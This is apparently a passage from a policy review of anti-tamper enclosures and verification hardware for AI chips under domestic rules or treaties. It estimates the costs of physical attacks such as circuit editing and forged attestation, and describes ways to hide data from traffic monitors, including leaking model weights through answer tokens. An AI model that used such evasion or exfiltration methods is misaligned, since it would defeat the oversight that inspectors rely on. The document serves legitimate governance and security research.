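An attacker has to find a circuit before editing it, and Li's estimate gives some idea of the time and expertise this might take. Li proposes an AI chip with the model permanently built into its wiring, and estimates that a thief would need three to six months and doctoral-level knowledge of semiconductors to recover the model by taking the chip apart and reconstructing its circuits from microscope images. The estimate is probably too low for a current accelerator, because it is for a 28-nanometer chip, several generations older than an H100, and relies on a 2011 paper on reverse engineering.

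Li concludes that the design would raise the cost of theft to more than $50,000, but at Li's own rates, $50,000 would rent the laboratory for only five to ten days. Renting it every day for three months would cost at least $450,000, excluding labor. The $50,000 estimate makes sense only if the thief needs the instruments for a small part of the project.

An operator with thousands of identical accelerators has to pay only once to learn their design. According to the abstract of Sencan's talk on detonating GPUs (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025), an attacker with enough time to image a chip can learn its secrets and its design. Although the secrets may differ from chip to chip, the design is the same throughout the production run. If the operator spent $2 million on equipment and used the results on 10,000 chips, the cost would be $200 per chip.

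Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design, which would reduce even that cost, because an attacker could download the plans. I think publishing is still worthwhile, since a state that had helped to design the processor would have the plans anyway. But once the design was public, the designers could not rely on the cost of reverse engineering to deter an attack.

### Costs by type of attack

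Decapping, probing and chip substitution have very different costs, but most of the numbers needed to compare them are missing. In the table, "none found" means no public estimate was found, though one may exist.

| Attack | Fixed cost | Cost per device | Skill | Time | Risk of ruining the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decapping alone | None found | None found | None found | About a day, including other preparation | Ruin "likely" when followed by probing, but no rate found |
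| Probing to recover a whole design | $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day | Not applicable, since the design is shared | Doctoral level | 3 to 6 months | Certain, because the attacker dismantles the chip |
| Probing through power use or radio emissions | About $70,000 | None found | Expert | None found | None found |
| Editing one circuit after decapping | None found | Probably under $1,000 | Trained operator, available for hire | Under an hour, plus preparation | None found |
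| Substitution with a forged attestation | Under $1,000 | None found | Hobbyist | About 15 minutes to get a key | None found |
| Substitution of a counterfeit security chip | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The missing numbers in the last column matter most, because an operator who wants to train a model needs the chip to work afterwards, while an attacker who only wants to read its design can sacrifice it. An accelerator is also harder to open without damage than a microcontroller, because its package contains several parts. O'Gara and colleagues note that someone might tamper with the connections between the computing chips, the memory and the layer that joins them. Replacing one of these parts would probably be much harder than swapping a component on the circuit board, but they do not estimate the cost.

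The cheapest attack in the table is substitution with a forged attestation. It requires no work on the accelerator, because the key comes from the server's main processor. An enclosure would raise the attack's cost only if it covered that processor as well as the accelerator.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker needs *N* working altered chips. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt ruins a chip worth *V*. The attacker also spends a fixed amount *F* on equipment, research and practice. On average it will need *N*/*s* attempts, of which *N*/*s* − *N* will fail. The expected cost is therefore:

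*F* + (*N*/*s*)*c* + *N*(1/*s* − 1)*V*

The table uses illustrative inputs. *N* is 10,000, the smallest number of chips that Petrie's design is meant to protect, and *c* is $1,000, the upper end of Happel's estimate for one edit. *V* is about $30,000, the value of an H100 given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Nobody has measured *s* for an accelerator, so the table includes several values. It leaves out the fixed cost.

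| Success rate | Attempts needed | Cost of the attempts | Value of the ruined chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,101 | $10.1 million | $3.0 million | $13.1 million |
| 95% | 10,526 | $10.5 million | $15.8 million | $26.3 million |
| 90% | 11,111 | $11.1 million | $33.3 million | $44.4 million |
| 50% | 20,000 | $20 million | $300 million | $320 million |
| 10% | 100,000 | $100 million | $2.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

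Buying another 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. With no fixed cost, the attack costs the same as a second fleet when *s* = (*V* + *c*)/2*V*, which is about 0.52 for these inputs. Below that success rate, buying more chips would be cheaper, but only if the attacker can find chips without governance hardware, since a second fleet with the same restrictions would be no use.

Ruined chips account for most of the total cost once the failure rate exceeds *c*/*V*, or about 3 percent. A small change in reliability can therefore matter more than a large change in price, although Happel and his critics mostly argued about what an edit costs and whether one is possible. At a 95 percent success rate, halving the price of an attempt would save the attacker about $5 million, while raising the success rate to 98 percent would save $10 million.

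An enclosure makes each attempt more expensive because the attacker has to get through the wall first. A tamper-responsive enclosure also ruins more chips. If it destroyed nine chips out of ten, the total cost would rise from $26 million to $2.8 billion, even if getting through the wall cost nothing. A tamper-evident enclosure would barely change the total, since breaking a seal doesn't damage the chip.

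An attack also costs less per accelerator when the enclosure holds more of them. If it holds *m* accelerators and an attempt either frees or destroys them all, the cost of getting in is spread across *m* accelerators. Suppose getting in costs $60,000. With one accelerator per enclosure, buying ungoverned chips would be cheaper even if every attempt succeeded. With 72 accelerators in a rack, getting in would cost only $833 per accelerator, and the attack would be cheaper than buying ungoverned chips if slightly more than half of the attempts succeeded. A rack-sized enclosure therefore needs either a much stronger wall or a more reliable tamper response than an enclosure around a single chip.

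**Fixed costs.** An attacker who spent $100 million developing a technique would add $10,000 to the cost of each of 10,000 chips, and would then need a success rate of about 62 percent to do better than buying a second fleet. The same expense would add only $100 per chip if spread over a million chips. High development costs can therefore deter a small project while doing little to deter a state with a large stock of accelerators. Chips wrecked during practice are also a fixed cost, but a modest one, since 200 H100s would cost $6 million.

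Under Petrie's design, an attacker might have to make 5,000 edits to each chip. Even if every edit succeeded, the attack would be cheaper than buying chips only if each edit cost less than $6. If one edit in 10,000 ruined the chip, 61 percent of chips would survive, as calculated earlier, and each edit would have to cost less than about $1.30. At an hour per edit, altering 10,000 chips would take about 5,700 instruments running nonstop for a year.

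Petrie assumes an attacker with a budget of $1 billion for 10,000 chips. That is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. The same money could buy more than 33,000 H100s, so the scenario is realistic only if the attacker cannot get ungoverned chips. It is still a demanding test of an enclosure. If unlocking a chip cost $1,000, the attacker could succeed with 10,000 chips even if about three-quarters of its attempts failed.

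### What the model leaves out

Detection may well matter more than any of the costs above. If a company would lose $1 billion if caught, a 10 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $100 million, nearly four times the cost of altering 10,000 chips at a 95 percent success rate. The risk of detection is likely to increase with each failure, because someone has to explain the missing or ruined accelerators.

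The market price of a chip can be the wrong value for *V*. An operator under export controls may be unable to replace a ruined H100 at any reasonable price, so *V* could be far more than $30,000. A state that has left a treaty may be unable to use its locked chips at all, in which case *V* is very low. Both operators need to know how many working chips they can get from a limited stock. With 100,000 chips and a success rate of 50 percent, they can get at most 50,000, however much they spend.

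Time can also limit an attacker. At a 95 percent success rate and an hour per chip, one instrument would need about 14 months to produce 10,000 altered chips, while ten instruments would need about six weeks. If technicians had to spend a day preparing each chip, that would add about 48 person-years of work. A state could hire enough people to do this quickly, but for a company trying to keep the project secret, each new technician would be another potential whistleblower.

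Some attackers need only one success, which makes *N* equal to 1 in the model. For example, an operator might be able to forge a whole data center's reports with one stolen key. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the expected cost would be about $3.1 million plus the fixed cost. Requiring a different key from every device raises *N*, so careful record-keeping by the inspectors can help as much as a stronger enclosure.

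### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little unless one says who is attacking, and describes three tiers of attacker. The first is companies trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. Ansari expects them to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and license checks, or to disguise their workloads, and thinks current techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with this. The second is well-resourced groups outside government, which could measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but only on selected devices. The third is states with semiconductor laboratories, which could remove a chip's packaging, probe its circuits and edit them.

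Happel's price list raises a problem for this division. If anyone can hire a focused ion beam and its operator by the hour, circuit editing is not limited to states. A large AI company also has far more money and more accelerators than most groups in the second tier. It differs from them in having more to lose from being caught, which affects its motive rather than its ability.

Ansari also writes that editing or probing thousands of individual chips would be economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. The model supports this for Petrie's off-switch, but not for every design. If a single edit were enough to unlock an accelerator, a state could unlock 10,000 of them for tens of millions of dollars. Ansari points out elsewhere that flexHEG's guarantee processor is a single point of failure. That makes its enclosure especially important, because an operator who got inside might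 need to alter only one component per accelerator.

Ansari sees one advantage in enclosures, which let designers concentrate their defenses in one hardened barrier. Ansari thinks Petrie's small blocks leave little room for protection against power measurements and voltage disturbances. This criticism is only partly convincing. Petrie's main design stores no secret key, so power measurements would reveal little of value. The blocks could also be enlarged to fit protection, since even at three times their size they would take up only about 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Voltage disturbances are a more realistic concern, particularly if one disturbance could affect many blocks at once.

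When the attacker is a state, Ansari worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, which would reach every chip in a production run. In the model, almost all of this attack's cost is fixed. It requires no work on individual chips, ruins none of them and leaves no broken seals. A stronger enclosure would not make it more expensive.

### When an enclosure is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that flexHEG only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, and does not have to withstand every attack. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections, even though its verification was imperfect. The convention is a poor example because it has never had its own inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining. British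 and American experts did not visit Soviet sites until 1991.

Ansari applies a similar test to the first two tiers, where circumvention should cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. Whether either standard is good enough depends on which of the four threat scenarios the enclosure must handle.

A company under domestic oversight is the easiest case. Altering the 6,500 accelerators in the running example would cost about $17 million at a 95 percent success rate, which is too little to deter the owner of a $10 billion data center. If the company expected to gain $1 billion from the forbidden training run, a penalty of just under $1 billion would wipe out the expected profit, given the 99.9 percent chance of detection calculated earlier for 100 inspections and reliable seals. With poor seals and a 50 percent chance of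 detection, the penalty would have to be nearly $2 billion. A regulator can thus make up for a mediocre enclosure with heavier penalties, as long as the inspections are real and the company believes it will have to pay.

A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is much harder to deter in this way. It could spend $100 million on a technique and $17 million on using it, which together is only about 1 percent of the cost of that data center. Other governments cannot fine it as a regulator fines a company, so the deterrent is whatever they would do if they discovered the violation. The state can also spend money to avoid detection. Besides inspections and foreign intelligence, Petrie and Aarne suggest rewards for whistleblowers. An enclosure combined with these measures could be secure enough even if the enclosure alone was not.

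Ansari's standard for states does not help once a state has openly left a treaty. The enclosure then has to leave the state with too few working chips. If the state has *K* locked accelerators and needs *N* of them, its success rate in unlocking them must stay below *N*/*K*. A state with a million accelerators could get 6,500 working ones with a success rate of 0.65 percent, so the tamper response would have to disable more than 99.35 percent of the chips. The failed attempts would ruin chips with a market value of nearly $30 billion, but the state might not count this as a loss if it could not use them anyway.

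An enclosure might still be useful in this situation if it slowed the state down, because other governments would have more time to respond if unlocking the chips took a year instead of a week. Developers could try to measure the delay by giving a laboratory a batch of enclosures and recording how quickly it defeats them once it has found a working method. The time to the first success would give some indication of the fixed cost, and later attempts would show the cost and success rate per device.

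Protecting model weights requires the highest reliability, because one successful attack is enough to steal them. Li puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million or more. A state hosting a foreign model on its own machines could spend that much on attacks and break even if about 1 in 1,600 succeeded, ignoring the fixed cost. Li's figure is low for a leading model, so the real break-even rate could be lower.

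*V* hardly matters to an outside thief, because the ruined chips would belong to the victim, but the thief may get access to only a few machines before someone notices. With ten enclosures and a 1 percent chance of defeating each one, the thief would have about a 10 percent chance of getting the weights. The victim could reduce that chance without changing the enclosures, by keeping the model on fewer machines and watching them more closely.

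## Expert assessments and designs that enclose something else

Because there are so few measurements, assessments of enclosures for AI accelerators depend heavily on expert judgment. The most detailed assessment is by Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research institute. They reviewed the literature on computer security, machine learning and arms control, and interviewed 18 specialists. They asked the specialists to point out errors and omissions in their findings or to answer narrower technical questions, so the interviews were not a survey of opinion.

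Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale use of AI: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They are most doubtful about the chip features. They expect that without a major effort, these will have unfixable flaws that an operator could use to get around the rules, especially if the features are complex.

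### Why a repair might mean new chips

A manufacturer can often patch firmware, but it can fix a flaw in a chip's circuits or in the startup code in its read-only memory only by replacing the chip. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023 alone.

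The $120 billion is an illustration of scale, not a forecast. It assumes that every chip needs replacing at once and at full price, but owners replace their accelerators every few years anyway. If the chips were halfway through their useful lives, replacing them early would lose closer to $60 billion. However, many more accelerators are in use now than in 2023.

Some of the pessimism comes from the interviews, in which one hardware expert said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they had obtained. That is too sweeping, since Anderson's group extracted keys from the IBM 4758 through its software but never defeated its hardware. Other interviewees said that chipmakers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are reluctant to give up speed for security. More encouragingly, Baker and colleagues note that bypassing the iPhone's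 startup checks was common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

They allow that existing chips might be secure enough, but do not specify when. Their list of prerequisites requires, at a minimum, that nobody can disable a chip's startup checks, or read or overwrite its private key, without leaving evidence. Cameras and random inspections would have to find that evidence. Today's servers probably don't meet this minimum unless someone watches them, because an attack such as Battering RAM need not leave a trace.

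### The case for anti-tamper research

In their 2025 paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms, O'Gara and colleagues see similar weaknesses as a reason to invest in anti-tamper research. They favor layered defenses, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. They also argue that AI chips have short useful lives, which forces attackers to start again with each generation.

The value of a short lifetime depends on how long the first successful attack takes. Suppose a generation of accelerators is useful for five years. An attacker that needs two years to develop a technique can use the unlocked chips for three. An enclosure that delayed the attack by two more years would leave only one year of use, removing two-thirds of the benefit even though it eventually failed.

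However, this works only if the enclosure changes along with the chip. A standard tray or rack enclosure would save time on validation, but an attacker could use the same technique on every generation that fits inside it. If designers changed the enclosure each time, their own testers would have to start again too. Designers might compromise by keeping the outer dimensions and varying the sensors and materials. An operator that had helped to design the new version could still begin working on an attack before the chips went on sale.

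These reviews are not fully independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote both the RAND review and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND review and a large Oxford report on the same subject.

### Leaving the accelerator untrusted

The main alternative is to accept that an operator may control the accelerator and to put the checks in a separate device. Its designers can use simple parts with published designs and do not have to compete on speed. Inspectors can attach it to accelerators already in use. Baker and colleagues count flexHEG's guarantee processor as a device of this kind, although the most ambitious versions of flexHEG also lock the accelerator.

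The operator would first declare what its accelerators had computed. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between machines. A "trusted cluster", a small group of computers guarded by both sides, would rerun random parts of the declared work and compare the results. The inspecting side would supply and operate these computers so that it could trust the answers, and the operator's side would protect its secrets by controlling everything that left the room. Power sensors in the data center would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.

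The taps, sensors and trusted cluster still need physical protection, as do the wires connecting them to the accelerators. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems for the sensor method. But a sensor gives off little heat, and an inspector can replace a faulty one without throwing away a $30,000 chip.

A separate device also collects less information. If power measurements could account for a data center's computing only to within 5 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), an operator with 100,000 accelerators could hide the work of 5,000, enough to complete the forbidden 10^26-operation run in about four months. As developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, an operator could hide a more capable model within the same margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore think these methods best suit the early years of an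 agreement.

Network taps can be more precise, but the fastest links run between accelerators that share a board or rack, and tapping those would require new hardware beside the chips. Even on a slower link of 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Encryption such as that in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks is another obstacle because it hides the traffic from inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys only to analysis computers that the operator supervises, or turning confidential computing off during ordinary work. Turning it off would improve verification but remove some protection for the operator's models.

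### How much to enclose

The Oxford report examines enclosures of several sizes. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers and that militaries will want to keep their AI work secret. They still think that states could learn to verify rules on data-center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Besides flexHEG's option of enclosing single chips, they consider three larger boundaries:

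| Enclosure | Best use | Physical protection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod of dozens to hundreds of accelerators | Checking training or answers produced by one group of chips | A monitored shell with a gateway for data | Inspectors may have to watch every repair |
| Shipping container | Military computing at a secret location | A sealed shell with several independent tamper signals | Repairs require a return to the inspection site |
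| Whole data center | Large sites, including those with older chips | Monitored entrances, equipment and network connections | Someone may smuggle in a tiny transmitter |

A pod is a natural unit because developers already group accelerators this way, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping each pod at least a few feet from other equipment, so that nearby devices cannot easily pick up its emissions. They do not know how much efficiency an operator would lose by having inspectors present for all hardware work.

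The container is their most speculative proposal. Both sides would inspect its contents at a shared facility, seal it and let its owner take it anywhere. The container would keep sending tamper signals through the owner's network, which would conceal the container's location. If it lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. The signals could still reveal the location. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note exactly when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but less precise sensors might also miss a break-in.

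A container may be able to run for years without repairs. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a container with four 72-accelerator racks would have about 40 hardware faults a year. If one fault in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, the owner would lose about 12 of the 288 accelerators in three years. A military could cover that loss with spare capacity, but a fault in the shared cooling or power system could still stop the whole container.

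For a whole data center, inspectors would do most of their work at the start, checking the building and recording where each piece of equipment is. They would return for equipment changes and random or short-notice inspections. Between visits, cameras, radar, microphones and vibration sensors would watch for tampering. Harack and colleagues argue that if each monitoring system had its own key, an attacker would have to defeat several at once. That is plausible, but they report no test of such a system against a team trying to break it.

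### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues develop the data-center approach in the most detail. They propose fingerprinting all traffic that enters or leaves a cluster, using a gateway that sits on every connection between the cluster and the outside world.

1. The gateway receives each packet of data, normally after the data center has removed the outer layer of encryption.
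2. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could conceal a message. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
3. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the packet's contents and sends only that to the inspectors.
4. The operator stores the full contents.
5. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a protected facility, which confirms that it fits the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it, without showing the data to the inspectors.

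Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters divide the light in the fiber, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment without interfering. The gateway needs random numbers to overwrite the headers, and the two sides generate them together. Each commits to a binary number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them digit by digit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. As long as one side chooses randomly, the other cannot control the result.

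The software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second, but the complete gateway still needs testing on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

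The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Small differences in computer arithmetic can change which token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces next, so the verification facility has to tolerate some mismatches. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

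Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close this leak. Cankaya and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which in 2026 released software that does this for a leading production model, apparently with little loss of speed. An operator could also send a message by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but only at about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years.

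A thousand bits can hold about 125 characters of text, which may be enough for the result of a forbidden computation. An operator might secretly run a powerful model inside the data center and send out only its answer to one important question. The gateway is meant to stop results from leaving and does not directly prevent the computation, so inspectors would also need to measure how much work the accelerators were doing.

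An employee could carry data out of the building on a one-terabyte drive in a pocket. Technicians would regularly carry parts in and out for repairs, and inspectors would have to check or destroy any that could store data. The operator might also send signals by radio, through the power lines or by varying the building's heat. Cankaya and colleagues require physical monitoring of the building but leave the design of that monitoring to others.

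This approach works with accelerators of any age and doesn't require sensors fitted against a hot chip or a self-destruct mechanism. But inspectors have to establish that a building full of electronics has no other way to communicate. Harack and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder as transmitters shrink and small drones make them easier to deliver. Any of the building's employees or visitors might also help the operator.

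### Tamper evidence as the standard for states

When the adversary is a state, Ansari would settle for tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspection. Inspectors might notice a broken seal, cut open a sample chip and find altered circuits, or discover that the devices on site do not match a register. Ansari considers physical inspection usable now, while flexHEG-style verification still needs research.

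This standard may also be easier for states to accept, because a seal records what they do without stopping them. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject hardware that gives a few chip-producing countries such power over their computers.

Against an overt adversary, tamper evidence only warns other governments, and its usefulness depends on how long the forbidden project takes. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a 10^26-operation run in about six days, or two weeks at a more realistic 40 percent of capacity. Governments would struggle to agree on sanctions that quickly unless they had prepared them in advance. At 40 percent, a run 100 times as large would take the same chips about four years, leaving plenty of time to respond. An agreement that relied on tamper evidence would therefore be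 safer if it limited how many accelerators a state could hold, as well as how the state used them.

Harack and colleagues suggest ways to make states lose more by leaving an agreement. States could do their AI development only in large data centers at known locations, which rivals could attack if the agreement collapsed. The hardware could also encrypt each finished model with keys from both sides. A state that left before the inspectors approved the model would lose access to it and have to train it again.

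The double encryption protects the model only after it leaves the accelerators. During training, the unencrypted weights are in the chips' memory, so a state that broke into the machines on the last day of a three-month run might copy the weights before the encryption took effect. Preventing this would again require an enclosure that erases the memory before an intruder can read it.

### Devices that rivals can both trust

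The inspecting state fears a planted weakness and the host fears espionage or sabotage, so each needs a way to examine a verification device without giving the other a chance to alter it.

The most advanced chips are poorly suited to such examination. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to image their tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. Taking apart a random sample can reveal a backdoor that an attacker has to plant in many chips, but will probably miss one that needs only a single altered chip. Since no single check is sufficient, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several. Mutual monitoring of factories would help, but chipmakers would have to expose some of their most valuable trade secrets.

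Separate verification devices can use older, simpler chips, which laboratories can examine more thoroughly. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same published design, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. But simpler chips are slower and may not keep up with the fastest links between accelerators. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford planned to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, as a basis for later prototypes.

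If two states inspect a device in turn, the second could alter it during its own tests, however thorough the first inspection was. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a shared facility where both sides examine the hardware in each other's presence. Alternatively, the states could pass the device back and forth in a random order for an unpredictable number of rounds. Neither would know whether its turn was the last, so any alteration might be discovered in the next round. This works only if the tests are quick, cheap and good enough to detect the alteration.

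The enclosure raises the same problem, because a state that helped choose the seal's material might know how to repair it invisibly. Each side could address this by adding a seal of its own design. The inspecting state would then rely on its own seal, and the host would only have to confirm that this seal was harmless. A plain seal contains no electronics that could spy on the host, and Harack and colleagues think most tamper-evidence measures would not affect the host's security at all.

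This solution does not work for an enclosure that destroys the chip. If each state supplied its own sensors and either set could trigger the destruction, the inspecting state could sabotage the host's accelerators. If both sets had to agree, the host could plant a weakness in its own set so that the chip would survive a break-in.
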